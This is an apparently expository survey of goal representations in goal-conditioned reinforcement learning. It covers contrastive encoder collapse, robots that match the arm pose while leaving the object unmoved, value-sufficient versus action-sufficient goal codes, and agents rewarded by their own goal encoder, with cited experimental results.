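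Broad coverage does not guarantee that goal similarity falls, either. In another version of the imaginary-goal experiment, states in two small patches started with vectors at right angles to the goal vector, while all other states started close to it. The single-goal agent avoided the patches, and similarity fell towards zero in the rest of the maze. A second agent pursued a new random goal vector in each episode, so it visited the patches too. The patches' vectors already contrasted with those of the other states, so training put less pressure on the other states to move away from the goal. Their similarity did not fall to zero, and the agent often got trapped in small regions where it was slightly higher than elsewhere. The InfoNCE loss has no term that lowers goal similarity, so any reduction is a side effect that depends on which states appear together in the data.

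The correction cannot work if the encoder cannot separate the false target from the goal. In Theorem 2, ψ(g) stays fixed while the vectors of visited states move away from it. For the toy robot whose encoder ignores y, the positions (3, 1) and (3, 5) always produce the same output, so any update that moves one vector moves the other equally. Repeated visits to (3, 1) therefore do not move its vector away from the goal's. Until the robot reaches (3, 5), the encoder can learn the difference only from other pairs of positions that differ in y.

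Two experiments with unreachable goals may show a milder form of this problem. The tabular agent explored the whole maze and then wandered at random, because no state resembled the goal any more. When Liu and colleagues gave their neural-network agent an unreachable goal in a maze, it headed towards the goal, got stuck and left much of the maze unexplored. In the tabular version, each state's vector can change independently of the goal's, but a network tends to give nearby positions similar vectors, so the places closest to an unreachable goal may keep resembling it however often the agent visits them. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including whether the vectors had a fixed length.

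### What shared vectors add

The way vectors tie states together also makes the correction possible. In an ablation of the tabular version, Bastankhah and colleagues replaced the 16-number vectors with a lookup table that held a separate similarity score for each state-goal pair, and trained it with the same contrastive loss. The agent needed about 100 times as many samples to find the goal, and its final success rate was low.

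In the lookup table, a visit to state s changes the scores between s and other visited states, but not the score between s and the goal, because the goal has not yet appeared in the data. If s has a vector, however, moving that vector changes its similarity to everything, including the goal. The agent can therefore learn that s is not the goal before it has seen the goal. The ablation compares using vectors with using none, so it does not show that fewer dimensions would be better. The three-disk Tower of Hanoi has only 27 states, for which 16 dimensions are plenty.

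Liu and colleagues saw something similar with neural networks. When they replaced the inner product with a single network that received the state, action and goal together, pursuing one hard goal no longer worked better than practising on a range of goals. The smaller batch size may have contributed to this result, since they had to cut it from 256 to 32 for this comparison to fit in memory.

A neural network extends the sharing to places the agent has never visited. Bastankhah and colleagues added a third dimension to Four Rooms that the agent could move along freely but never needed to. The single-goal agent visited about 40% of the enlarged maze, compared with 65% for an agent that earned a bonus for novelty. One likely reason is that when the similarity falls in one place, it also falls in neighbouring places, so the agent can skip them. This could also make the agent skip a place it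 needs to pass through.

### Agents that follow vectors

Collapse can do more damage if the policy receives a vector instead of the goal itself, as it does in C-Slerp, the planner of Park and colleagues. C-Slerp's encoder places every state on a sphere, and the planner spaces waypoints evenly along an arc between the current state and the goal. A learned rotation R represents one typical jump forward in time. To choose the number of waypoints K, the planner favours values for which ψ(s) closely matches R^{K+1} ψ(g). The policy then pursues the farthest reachable waypoint, where reachable means that the critic gives the policy's proposed action a score of at least 0.4.

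C-Slerp learned to build towers of eight cubes without rewards or demonstrations. Versions with a fixed number of waypoints made little progress on this task.

A useful waypoint should correspond to a state the agent could be in. The derivation of C-Slerp handles this by assuming that the vectors are spread uniformly over the sphere, which makes every region an equally plausible place for a waypoint. Collapse breaks this assumption. Suppose the sphere is in three dimensions and all the states' vectors lie on a circle at height 0.8, as they might if training had left a large shared component. Two states on opposite sides of the circle have the vectors (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0, 0.8). If R leaves vectors unchanged, the midpoint of the arc between them is (0, 0, 1), which is not on the circle and so is not the vector of any state.

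No state has that vector, and its inner product with every state's vector is 0.8. The waypoint is therefore equally similar to every state and gives the policy no indication of where to go. If the state-action vectors lie on the same circle, the waypoint also passes the reachability check. The planner would work better if the vectors had collapsed onto a plane through the centre of the sphere, because the arc would then stay among the states' vectors. Even then, no waypoint could specify a feature that the encoder had dropped.

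The number of dimensions matters for long tasks. When Park and colleagues tested different code sizes on the eight-cube tower, only codes with at least 256 dimensions produced any success, and larger ones brought no consistent gain. A smaller code may merge different stages of the tower. It may also make the jumps in time too hard for a single rotation to represent. Success rates alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

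Swaminathan and colleagues trained policies that receive the direction and distance from the current position's vector to the goal's. To test how much a policy depends on the direction, they changed the direction while keeping the trained policy, the encoder and the distance the same. In a U-shaped maze, a simulated robot that could drive and turn, but not move sideways, reached its goal in 45.8% of trials with the original direction and 0.2% with the direction reversed. Giving the policy the direction for a different goal also reduced success substantially.

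In a puck-pushing task, reversing the direction cut success from 35.9% to 2.9%, although the robot still touched the puck often. This looks more like pushing competently towards the wrong place than losing the ability to push. Counting how often the puck reached the place indicated by the altered direction would settle the question.

Complete collapse would reduce the direction and distance to zero for every goal. Under dimensional collapse, the toy robot would stop as soon as its x-coordinate matched the goal's. Near-aliasing is also a problem because the method scales every direction to length 1. If the vectors for the robot's position and its goal should differ by 0.01 but the encoder makes errors of 0.02, the direction is mostly error. The policy still receives it at length 1, and the small distance is the only sign that something may be wrong.

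During training, the same method draws 32 previously visited states every 25 steps and sends the agent toward the one most similar to the goal, as measured by inner product. Swaminathan and colleagues tested this rule on random candidates in a maze where they could compute the shortest paths. At least one candidate lay on a shortest path to the goal in 78% of draws, but the rule chose such a candidate in only 13% to 19%, compared with 8% for random choice. Choosing the candidate with the shortest total distance, from the current state to the candidate and on to the goal, raised the figure to between 29% and 33%.

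These waypoints helped on tasks where the agent rarely reached the goal early in training, but they hurt performance on a task where a four-legged robot had to move a ball to a target. The robot's success rate was 12.9% with waypoints and 21.4% when it pursued the final goal directly.

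## Robot arms that match the goal pose and leave the object

Robots given photographs as goals often match the arm pose in the image without moving the object. Suppose a goal image shows a robot arm next to a block on the right side of a table, while the real block is on the left. The robot moves its arm to the position in the picture and stops, leaving the block on the left. In this mistake, known as arm matching, the robot competently reaches a wrong state that looks almost right, because it differs from the goal only in the position of the block. If an encoder gives the two states nearly the same vector, the aliasing is harmful, because reaching one requires pushing the block and reaching the other doesn't.

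Researchers first described the problem in planners that had no contrastive training. These planners predict the image that each candidate plan would produce and pick the plan whose image is closest to the goal. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018) illustrates two such plans, one based on pixels and one on the features of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. Both plans mainly moved the arm toward its position in an example image of success. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Know Thyself*, blame the arm's size, since comparing pixels gives large things more weight. Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*, add that the robot controls its arm directly but can move an object only by touching it in the right way, so matching the arm is the easier way to get closer to the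 goal image.

### How much more the arm counts

Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, measured the imbalance in a planner that compares images through DINOv2, an image encoder. They moved the arm and the object independently in simulated scenes. Moving only the hand 5 cm off target changed the feature distance 2.6 to 14 times as much as moving only the object off target by the task's tolerance. With raw pixels, the ratio was 6.3 to 35. The robot filled about half of the image but accounted for 72% to 79% of the squared feature distance between start and goal.

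An image with both the arm and the object in place would still have a distance of zero, so the imbalance alone doesn't make arm matching the best plan. But to push a block, the arm usually has to move away from its final pose first, which increases the distance. A planner that looks only a few moves ahead may never find a plan that later reduces the distance by more than this initial increase.

To rule out bad predictions as the cause, Sakib and colleagues let the planner test its candidate plans in an exact copy of the simulator. It still solved none of 72 episodes across six tasks that involved moving an object. On a task that required only reaching, it succeeded 96% of the time, so it could control the arm well.

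Liu and Ding (2026), in *DOCK*, found that the arm is only part of the problem. They compared 300 possible outcomes from each of 360 starting states and divided the feature distance to the goal image among the regions of the image. The background accounted for 64%, the robot for 33% and the object for 2.8%. In a separate test on 21 placement tasks, they removed the robot from the images. Across six encoders, the rank correlation between full-image feature distance and the object's true distance from its goal was still at most 0.11. The distance between the centre of the object's outline and its position in the goal image gave a correlation of 0.87.

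The features may still contain the object's position. Sakib and colleagues fitted a linear readout to the same DINOv2 features, and it located the object within each task's tolerance. In that case the encoder has kept the information, but the distance gives it too little weight. Liu and Ding's readouts estimated the distance from hand to object well on reaching tasks, with a correlation of 0.94, but on placement tasks the correlation between estimated and true distance from the goal was about 0.01. Liu and Ding ranked outcomes that all began from the same state, which may require finer distinctions. The two studies also used different encoders and scenes, so we can't tell from them how often the information is lost.

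### A contrastive critic that notices the block

In *Stabilizing Contrastive RL* (2023), Chongyi Zheng and colleagues trained contrastive RL on fixed datasets of robot images. On a block-pushing task, they compared its critic with that of GC-IQL, a goal-conditioned method that learns values without a contrastive loss. They gave both critics an observation in which the arm matched the goal image but the block was in the wrong place. GC-IQL scored this as a success, while the contrastive critic gave it a low score.

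Zheng's team suggests that hard negatives push the critic to use the objects as well as the arm. These are mismatched goals in a batch that happen to show the arm in the right position and the objects in the wrong ones. A critic that uses only the arm's position cannot reject them.

This pressure could depend on batch size, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the arm is equally likely to be in any of 200 positions, regardless of the state of the objects. A batch of 256 then contains about one negative with the same arm position as the true partner, and a batch of 2,048 contains about ten. An encoder that keeps only the arm position could not distinguish these negatives from the true partner, so its average InfoNCE loss could not fall below about 0.7 with the smaller batch and 2.4 with the larger one. Learning the block's position would remove most of that loss.

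The published comparison, one observation and an appendix that follows the scores over one trajectory, supports the explanation only weakly. GC-IQL also received its images through a variational autoencoder, which may blur or drop a small block because the block adds little to the reconstruction error. The comparison shows that the contrastive critic distinguished the misplaced block from the goal, but not that hard negatives were the reason. A better test would remove the negatives with matching arm positions and leave everything else unchanged.

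Another explanation is that slowly changing features grow fastest in the linear model of contrastive learning, whereas an autoencoder does not favor them. The features of a block that seldom moves could initially grow as fast as those of a fast-moving arm, even if the block contributed only a tenth as much variance. This would help the contrastive critic represent the block even without especially hard negatives.

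A perfect contrastive critic would not give a high score just because the arm matches the goal pose, because it scores how likely the goal is to follow the current state. Suppose the block is in place and the arm needs 10 steps to reach its final pose. In another state, the arm is already in its final pose, but the robot would need 15 steps to get behind the block, 20 to push it and 10 to return. An image comparison may score the second state higher, although it is 45 steps from the goal and the first is 10.

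### Design choices and the number of dimensions

Contrastive RL did not work well on these images without careful tuning. Zheng's team raised the success rate from 33% to 82% by drawing the initial weights of the encoders' last layers from a very narrow range around zero. All goals then start with almost the same vector, so the best starting point resembles complete collapse, and training has to spread the vectors out. If the range is too narrow, the vectors may stay collapsed, which the team suspects happens with initial weights of around 10⁻¹⁶.

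The choice of image encoder mattered about as much. A small convolutional network succeeded in 81% of trials and a much deeper residual network in 28%. Wang and colleagues later found that greater depth also didn't help on fixed datasets.

Zheng's team used a batch size of 2,048. They tried sizes from 512 to 4,096, and the gains from larger batches eventually stopped. This fits the idea that extra negatives help until the batch regularly contains enough confusable goals. But larger batches also make the gradient less noisy, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

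Their test of vector length is harder to reconcile with the view that having few dimensions is a fault. Encoders with 16 outputs succeeded more often than those with 128 or 512. A tabletop scene with one arm and one block has few moving parts, so 16 numbers could easily be enough to encode the position of everything that matters. The larger encoders could represent more detail, but a fixed dataset may not have had enough examples for them to learn which details to ignore. Park and colleagues' planner, however, needed at least 256 dimensions to build a tower of eight cubes. The right number depends on the task, and a low count is evidence of arm matching only if the missing dimensions would have encoded the object.

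The larger encoders may also have left most of their outputs unused, so testing whether real compression helped would require comparing the trained encoders' effective ranks.

*Stabilizing Contrastive RL* compared its contrastive method with GC-IQL and with direct imitation of the recorded actions on a real robot. All three reached for a toy eggplant, which requires only moving the arm. The other tasks were to put a spoon to the left of a pot and to push a can against a wall. The contrastive method succeeded in six of ten trials on each, and the other two methods failed. Arm matching would produce this pattern, but a robot that tried to grasp the spoon and dropped it would fail too. With only ten trials per task, the contrastive method's true success rate could be well above or below 60%.

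### Changing the distance or the target

One remedy is to remove the robot from the comparison. Hu and colleagues used the robot's joint angles and known shape to work out which pixels it occupied, then scored the robot and the rest of the scene separately. With the robot's weight set to zero, the planner scores only the rest of the scene, so the goal image can leave out the robot or show a person's arm. Liu and Ding's arm-free tests suggest that removing the arm is not enough when the comparison uses the features of a large pretrained encoder, because the background still outweighs the object.

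Liu and Ding therefore trained an encoder to measure the object's movement. While a robot holds an object firmly, the object moves with the gripper, so the distance it has travelled can be calculated from the joint angles without position labels. The training images showed the scene without the robot, so the encoder could not infer the object's position from the arm. When used as a planning cost, the learned distance placed the object correctly in 15 of 21 tasks, as many as a cost based on the object's true position. The best frozen feature distance succeeded in nine. With the robot visible, the learned distance succeeded in 12 tasks and the best frozen feature distance in five. The method needs an outline of the object to select features, and they took this outline from the simulator.

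Mendonca and colleagues proposed measuring distance by the number of steps between two images. A robot can change its arm pose in a few steps, so this measure should give more weight to objects. Sakib and colleagues tested a learned distance of this kind and found that the arm's travel time still dominated it. The table gives success rates in percent from their tests with exact simulation:

| What the planner tries to reduce | Six object tasks | Closing a drawer | Reaching with a wall present |
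|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distance to the final goal image | 0 | 100 | 96 |
| Learned number of steps to the goal | 0 | 100 | 42 |
| Cost trained on states the planner visited | 68 | 100 | 83 |
| Feature distance to a recorded image 20 steps ahead | 90 | Not tested | Not tested |

The trained cost in the third row measures the distance from hand to object before contact and from object to goal afterwards. It worked well in the exact simulator, but success fell to nearly zero with a learned predictor, which could not resolve the details of contact.

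The last row keeps the faulty distance and changes only the target. In a recording where the arm pushes an object, copying the arm's next pose also moves the object, so the planner can succeed while mainly matching the arm. This result is an upper bound because the target images came from a recording of the same episode the planner had to solve. Sakib and colleagues' practical version, Graph Anchors, finds a route to the goal through the training data and aims for a point a few moves ahead. On Push-T, where a disk pushes a T-shaped block, it raised success on goals 150 steps away from 5% to 71%. Nearby targets alone were not enough, since success was only 30% when the route could jump freely between recordings. Many of those jumps required the block to move without any recorded push.

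### Changing the goal image

Some systems generate the goal image from a written instruction, and the generator can show the wrong object. In *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026) compared several image generators by how well robot policies performed with their images. Showing the correct object in the correct final place had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with success, while photorealism had almost none. They then trained generators to mark where the object is and where it should end up before drawing the image. With one policy, the robot completed five consecutive tasks in 30.9% of attempts using these images, compared with 4.4% using images from Gemini 3 Pro Image, a much larger general-purpose generator. But on a second benchmark, Gemini's images worked best.

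Irrelevant details can also mislead a policy when the goal image shows the right object. In *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy* (2026), a policy given goal images succeeded in 40% of trials on two pushing tasks with three objects, while one given a more abstract visual prompt succeeded in 70%. The researchers suspect that small accidental shifts in the goal image distracted the policy from the main task.

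A mask avoids such distractions by marking only the target's pixels. Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, gave a robot a new mask of its target at every step. In simulation it reached 99.9% of targets, including objects it had not seen in training. Agents that received a close-up picture of the target learned poorly. Because the picture was a close-up, the comparison doesn't test arm matching directly, and arm-matching robots already do well at tasks like reaching. A mask of the object's current position also doesn't specify where to put the object. On a real robot, one object detector often marked the wrong things, and the agent pursued these false masks because it earned a reward for making the mask larger.

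Giving the object too much weight can also reduce success. In *Supervise What Decides Success*, Hara and Suzuki (2026) examined a cube-stacking task that requires the hand to finish within 2 cm of its goal position and the cube within 4 cm. In a planner trained from scratch, a linear readout of the hand's position was off by 3.2 cm, so even the hand's position was not encoded precisely enough for the task. Training the encoder to record both positions raised success from 30% to 35%, while training it on either position alone gave no significant gain. In a second planner with a frozen DINOv2 encoder, they trained only the predictor to record these positions. Success rose by 4.2 percentage points with both positions but fell by 7.7 points with the cube's position alone.

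## Cube tasks: goals equally far away that need different actions

Two goals can be equally far from an agent but lie in opposite directions. If an encoder keeps only the distance, both goals get the same vector, and a policy that receives this vector can't select the right direction for each. In *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of confusion explains why some robot agents fail to move cubes to their targets. Those agents' encoders learned by predicting values, not by contrastive training, so only part of the argument applies to contrastive encoders.

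The agents build on *HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023), which trains two policies on a fixed dataset. The high-level policy proposes a subgoal, here 25 steps ahead, as a code of ten numbers rather than a full description. The low-level policy receives this code with the current state and chooses actions to reach the subgoal. The encoder that defines the code is an inner layer of the value network, which learns how far each state is from each goal. The encoder also takes the current state as input, so it computes ψ(s, g), whereas a standard contrastive encoder computes ψ(g).

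### A distance without a direction

Hyeon and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent on the number line. The agent is at an integer s, can move by +1 or −1, and pays a penalty of 1 for each step until it reaches the goal. The optimal value is

V*(s, g) = −(1 − γ^|s−g|) / (1 − γ)

The value depends only on the distance |s − g|, so an encoder that outputs |s − g| allows perfect value prediction. But the goals s + 1 and s − 1 then share the code 1 and the value −1, although one requires a step to the right and the other a step to the left. An encoder that outputs s − g allows equally accurate value prediction and also preserves the direction.

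With the distance code, if goals on both sides are equally common, the best the agent can do is step each way with probability 1/2. After each step, the encoder computes a new distance, which again fits two goals, so the agent wanders. If it starts five steps from its goal, it gets there within 11 steps only about 15% of the time. It doesn't settle at a wrong goal, because the code is zero only at the right one.

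HIQL proves that in a deterministic environment, a goal-only code ψ(g) that preserves the optimal value also contains enough information to choose the optimal action, which seemed to rule this problem out. The policy can use the code to compare the states it could move to, as with the exact list of distances in *Dual Goal Representations*. It can't make this comparison with ψ(s, g), because it has the code for its current state but not for the next ones. On the number line, a distance of 1 could become 0 or 2 after a step to the right, depending on which side the goal is on.

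The HIQL paper acknowledges that adding the state might lose the guarantee. It keeps the state because doing so improved performance, and suggests that such a small code would mostly hold information about the goal. *NFTR* (2026), a later method built on HIQL, cites the proof in support of the state-dependent encoder, for which the guarantee might not hold.

A goal-only code has the opposite drawback. If the value is zero only at the goal itself, a goal-only code that predicts every value must give each goal its own vector, as the exact list of distances does. It therefore has to keep details that don't affect any action, such as image noise, unless images of the same underlying state count as one goal.

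### Value-sufficient and action-sufficient codes

Let S be the state, G the goal, Z the code, V the optimal value and A an action drawn from the optimal policy. Hyeon and colleagues call a code value-sufficient if

I(V; G | S, Z) = 0

and action-sufficient if

I(A; G | S, Z) = 0

In other words, once the state and the code are known, the full goal adds nothing to a prediction of the value or the action. These quantities, which can be called the value gap and the action gap, measure how much information the code has lost. On the number line with equally common goals, the distance code has a value gap of zero and an action gap of ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

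The action gap limits every policy that uses the code. Hyeon and colleagues measure a policy's error by its average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the optimal policy, a measure of mismatch between probability distributions that is zero only when they agree. They split this error into two parts:

E[KL(P(A|S,G) ‖ π(A|S,Z))] = E[KL(P(A|S,Z) ‖ π(A|S,Z))] + I(A; G | S, Z)

Here P(A|S,Z) is the optimal policy averaged over all the goals that share a code. The first term on the right is modelling error, which more training or a better network can reduce. The last term is the action gap, which depends only on the encoder. On the number line, a policy that steps each way half the time has an error of 0.69 nats, all of it from the action gap. A policy that steps right 80% of the time has an error of 0.92 nats, of which 0.22 is modelling error.

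Their Proposition 6.2 gives the action gap of any value-sufficient code:

I(A; G | S, Z) = I(A; G | S, V) − I(A; Z | S, V)

The first term on the right is the information the goal provides about the action when the value is already known. It is positive whenever goals with the same value need different actions. The second term is the part of this information that the code keeps. For the code s − g, both terms are ln 2, so the gap is zero. For the distance code, the second term is zero, so the gap is ln 2. Training an encoder to predict values does not directly reward increasing the second term.

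### Exact measurements on a small grid

Hyeon and colleagues built a 4 × 4 grid world called Discrete Cube to compute these quantities exactly. An agent moves a red cube and a blue cube by walking, picking them up and placing them. Each goal specifies one cube and its target square. The world has 4,352 reachable states and 32 goals, few enough to find every optimal action by exhaustive search.

They compared four reference codes. Displacement in the table means the horizontal and vertical offsets from the agent to the target cube and from the cube to its goal square:

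| Code | What it keeps | Value gap | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Which cube is held, which is the target, both displacements | 0 | 0 |
| Signs | The same, but only the signs of the displacements | 0.99 | 0.0003 |
| Distances | Which cube is held, both distances | 0 | 0.08 |
| Value only | The optimal value | 0 | 0.23 |

Suppose the agent is holding the red cube in the middle of the grid, one step from its goal square, and all four neighbouring squares are free. The distance code is the same for all four possible goals, so the agent has a one-in-four chance of moving the right way. The code with only signs doesn't encode how far away the goal is, but the agent rarely needs this to choose its next step.

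To test control, they used what they call the mixed policy:

π(a | s, z) = E[P*(a | s, G) | S = s, Z = z]

The policy averages the optimal actions in state s for all goals that share code z. It has no modelling error, so a well-trained imitator would approach it. For each code, the researchers ran 50 attempts at each of 600 tasks and allowed up to six steps more than the shortest solution. They also tested codes from a library of 2,000 randomly generated codes.

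Success depended much more on the action gap than on the value gap. The full and signs codes did well, while the distance code did worse and the value-only code worse still. Among codes with a value gap below 0.2, success rose with I(A; Z | S, V), which is consistent with the proposition.

This result follows partly from the set-up, because the action gap is defined as the mixed policy's average divergence from the optimal one. The more informative finding is that the value gap is a poor substitute for the action gap. An engineer who checked only how well each code predicts values would approve the two worst codes in the table.

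### When a shared vector leads to the wrong goal

The grid experiment counted only successes, so it doesn't show how often the agent delivered a cube to a different goal's square. We can still use the mixed policy to work out when confusing goals would reliably lead the agent to the wrong place.

Suppose goals A and B lie at opposite ends of a corridor, each five steps from the start, and a goal-only encoder gives them the same vector. The policy then can't tell which goal is the command. If a share p of the training examples with this vector have goal A, the mixed policy steps towards A with probability p and towards B with probability 1 − p. The chance that it reaches A first is

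p⁵ / (p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵)

The table gives this chance, the average number of steps before the agent reaches either end, and the action gap:

| Share of A in the data | Reaches A first | Average steps | Action gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 88% | 19 | 0.67 |
| 90% | Above 99.99% | 6 | 0.33 |
| 99% | Above 99.99% | 5 | 0.06 |

These figures hold even when the command is B. With an even split, the agent moves back and forth and may end up at either goal. When A's share is 90%, the agent walks almost straight to A whatever the command, so a command for B sends it efficiently to the wrong goal. Longer corridors amplify small imbalances. When A's share is 60% and the goals are 20 steps away, the agent reaches A first 99.97% of the time.

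The action gap is an average over the data, so it shrinks as goal B becomes rare, even though the error becomes more reliable. A small gap therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent follows every command. Average success can mislead in the same way. If 90% of test commands are for A, the agent succeeds about 90% of the time even though it almost never reaches B on command.

The calculation assumes the same mix of goals at every state in the corridor, but real data would often differ. If every training trajectory starts in the middle and goes straight to its goal, all the examples on A's side have goal A. The agent's first step then decides which end it reaches, and it walks there directly. With a 60% share for A, it reaches A 60% of the time rather than the calculated 88%, and always in five steps. Even with perfectly balanced data, half of its trips could end at the wrong goal without the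 agent ever turning back.

The outcome also depends on the type of policy. If the mix is the same at every state, a policy that always takes its most probable action goes to A every time once A's share exceeds half. A policy that outputs an average of the recorded movements would stand still if A's share were 50% and drift slowly towards A if it were 60%.

### Training the encoder through the policy

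Hyeon and colleagues propose to train the encoder together with the low-level policy. The loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded action:

L = E[−log π(A | S, ψ(S, G))]

If the data contain optimal actions, this loss equals H(A | S, G), the randomness of the optimal policy, plus the KL error described above. The action gap is one part of that error, so it can't exceed the loss minus H(A | S, G). An encoder whose loss is within 0.05 nats of the minimum therefore has an action gap of at most 0.05 nats. The encoder receives the true goal during training and isn't needed at test time, when the high-level policy predicts the code.

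The first experiment tested the low-level policy by itself on the cube tasks of *OGBench* (2024), a benchmark for learning to reach goals from fixed datasets. The policy received true subgoals from an optimal trajectory instead of predicted ones. Policies with the policy-trained code still did much better than those with the value-trained code, so bad subgoals cannot explain the difference. The value network also seemed sound, because its estimates usually rose along optimal trajectories. But that check compared states several steps apart, so it doesn't establish that the value-trained code was fully value-sufficient.

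The next table gives success rates in percent for the complete agents. "Play" datasets come from a near-optimal planner and "noisy" ones from a planner with added randomness. The last column shows the better of two value-learning methods that use no subgoals:

| Task | Value-trained code | Policy-trained code | Best method without subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes, play | 26 | 42 | 69 |
| Two cubes, noisy | 25 | 29 | 20 |
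| Three cubes, play | 16 | 41 | 30 |
| Three cubes, noisy | 9 | 19 | 14 |
| Four cubes, play | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| Four cubes, noisy | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Tabletop scene, play | 56 | 78 | 54 |
| Cubes from images | 5 | 53 | 13 |
| Tabletop scene from images | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The policy-trained code did better than the other code on every task, with the largest gains on four cubes and on images. But on the easiest task, a method without subgoals beat both codes by a wide margin, so the encoder was not the only thing limiting the hierarchical agents.

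A more flexible policy did not improve the value-trained code's results on the cube tasks. Hyeon and colleagues replaced the standard policies, which centre on a single action, with flow matching, a generative method that can represent several distinct actions for the same input. On the play datasets, the value-trained code stayed at 26% with two cubes and went from 16% to 15% with three. The policy-trained code reached 43% and 45%. This fits the idea that the missing information limited performance, since a better policy can reduce only the modelling error. But the researchers did not measure action gaps on these tasks, so the value-trained code could also contain the right information in a form that was hard for the policy to use.

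Keeping all the information isn't enough either. When the high-level policy had to predict the full subgoal state, it succeeded 27% of the time with two cubes and 23% with three. The full state is action-sufficient, but it contains many irrelevant details that are hard to predict. The high-level policy predicted the policy-trained code more accurately than the value-trained one, with squared errors of 0.30 and 0.53 on the two-cube task, so some of the overall gain may come from better subgoals.

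Earlier work had also trained such encoders with policy gradients, but without this explanation. In the HIQL paper, letting the low-level policy's loss adjust the encoder improved results on image-based mazes, which Park and colleagues attributed to better retention of goal information. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a slight improvement on maze tasks from a similar change. Hyeon and colleagues describe their value-trained encoder as frozen while the policies learn. If it was also frozen in the image-based tasks, their comparison overstates the advantage over the original HIQL.

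Hyeon and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee has limits. It assumes access to the true distribution of states, goals and optimal actions, but a fixed dataset may cover some of them poorly. Recorded actions are often suboptimal, so training gives more weight to those that the value network rates highly, but errors in the values can still affect the encoder. The high-level policy must also be able to predict the code, which action sufficiency doesn't ensure. The corridor also raises the concern that merging a rare goal with a common one increases the loss only slightly, because the loss is an average, even if the agent can then no longer reach the rare goal on command.

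### Contrastive encoders on the same problem

The standard contrastive critic, φ(s, a) · ψ(g), is protected from the number-line failure partly because its encoder ψ receives only the goal, so the same vector must work from every state. The goals s + 1 and s − 1 are equally far from s, but from s + 1, the first is zero steps away and the second is two. An ideal contrastive encoder merges goals only if their probabilities stay in proportion for every state and action, so it has to separate these two.

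The critic also takes an action as input, which Hyeon and colleagues found makes a difference in value learning. They trained an encoder inside a Q-function, which estimates the value of each action in a state. A code that preserves these values for every action also preserves which action is best. (Their proof assumes that the optimal policy chooses at random among equally good actions.) On the play datasets, this code matched the policy-trained one with two cubes, at 42%. With three cubes, it reached 32%, while the policy-trained code reached 41%. A contrastive critic compares actions in a similar way, but its scores reflect the behaviour in the data rather than optimal behaviour.

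Neither protection holds if the encoder has too few dimensions. *DAGR* (Lei, Yang et al., 2026) points out that a goal-only encoder must use one map to keep the information relevant to action for all states. If no map of the available size can do this, the encoder loses some of that information. For example, the positions of four cubes take 12 numbers, so a continuous goal-only encoder with ten outputs can't give every arrangement its own vector. An encoder that also receives the state could use its ten numbers for the cube that the robot should move next. Contrastive encoders usually have at least 64 outputs, but dimensional collapse can leave far fewer in use.

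However, adding the state does not reliably solve the problem. Lei and colleagues designed a module that adjusts an existing goal code to the current state. With state inputs, the module improved success on all but one of the maze navigation tasks but sometimes reduced it on manipulation tasks and puzzles.

Contrastive goal-only encoders have done poorly on cube tasks, but the results don't show why. In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park and colleagues tested TRA, a contrastive encoder that doesn't receive actions, on tasks that included moving cubes. With a value-learning algorithm, the agent succeeded on 7% of two-cube tasks using TRA's code, compared with 35% using raw goals and 60% using the distance-based code. With contrastive RL, the success rates were 5%, 11% and 24%, respectively. TRA may have merged cube positions that need different actions, or the algorithms may have been unable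 to use its code, as in the point maze.

Contrastive training can preserve the direction from state to goal if the positive pairs depend on it. In *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL*, Daval, Peri and colleagues (2026) used InfoNCE to train an encoder ψ(s, g) to match a state and a nearby goal with the sequence of actions that led from the state to the goal. The negatives are action sequences from elsewhere in the data. On the number line, the goals s + 1 and s − 1 would be paired with different actions, so giving them the same code would raise the loss. State-goal pairs that need the same actions get similar codes, even in different parts of a maze.

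This deliberate merging helped the agent generalize. Daval and colleagues built a grid world of five identical rooms and trained a goal-reaching policy in one of them. HIQL alone failed to transfer to the other rooms, but HIQL with the contrastive encoder, which had seen data from all five, solved the task in every room. In a 20-room version with four training rooms, HIQL with the encoder generalized to 12 of the 16 new rooms, compared with eight for HIQL alone. Adding the contrastive loss also improved HIQL by at least 17% on the smaller OGBench cube tasks. The encoder depends on data quality, because it can detect that two situations call for the same actions only if the recorded behaviour was similar in both.

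## Agents rewarded by the goal encoder itself

Some agents use the goal encoder to decide whether they have succeeded. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal as a pair: a vector that describes it and a function that measures progress towards it. If one encoder supplies both and confuses two goals, the agent can be rewarded for reaching the wrong one. Suppose the toy robot whose encoder ignores y receives the command (3, 5) and drives to (3, 1). Both positions have the same vector, so the robot earns the full reward, its failure doesn't show up in the rewards, and training makes it more likely to repeat the trip. In Four Rooms, goal similarity acted as a reward only through the critic, but some designers have used it directly as the reward.

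### DISCERN and its four decoys

Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, built an early agent of this kind, called DISCERN. It learns from images, with no reward from outside. For each attempt, the agent draws a goal image g from a buffer of 1,024 images it has seen before. It then acts for 50 or 100 steps and ends in a state s_T. The only reward comes at the end:

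r = max(0, ψ(s_T) · ψ(g))

The encoder ψ turns each image into a vector of 32 numbers and scales it to length 1. The reward is therefore 1 if the two vectors match and 0 if they are at least 90° apart.

To train the encoder, DISCERN mixes the goal with K decoys, which are other images from the buffer, and asks which of them the agent was pursuing, given only where it ended up. The loss is

L = −log [ exp(β ψ(s_T) · ψ(g)) / (exp(β ψ(s_T) · ψ(g)) + Σₖ exp(β ψ(s_T) · ψ(dₖ))) ]

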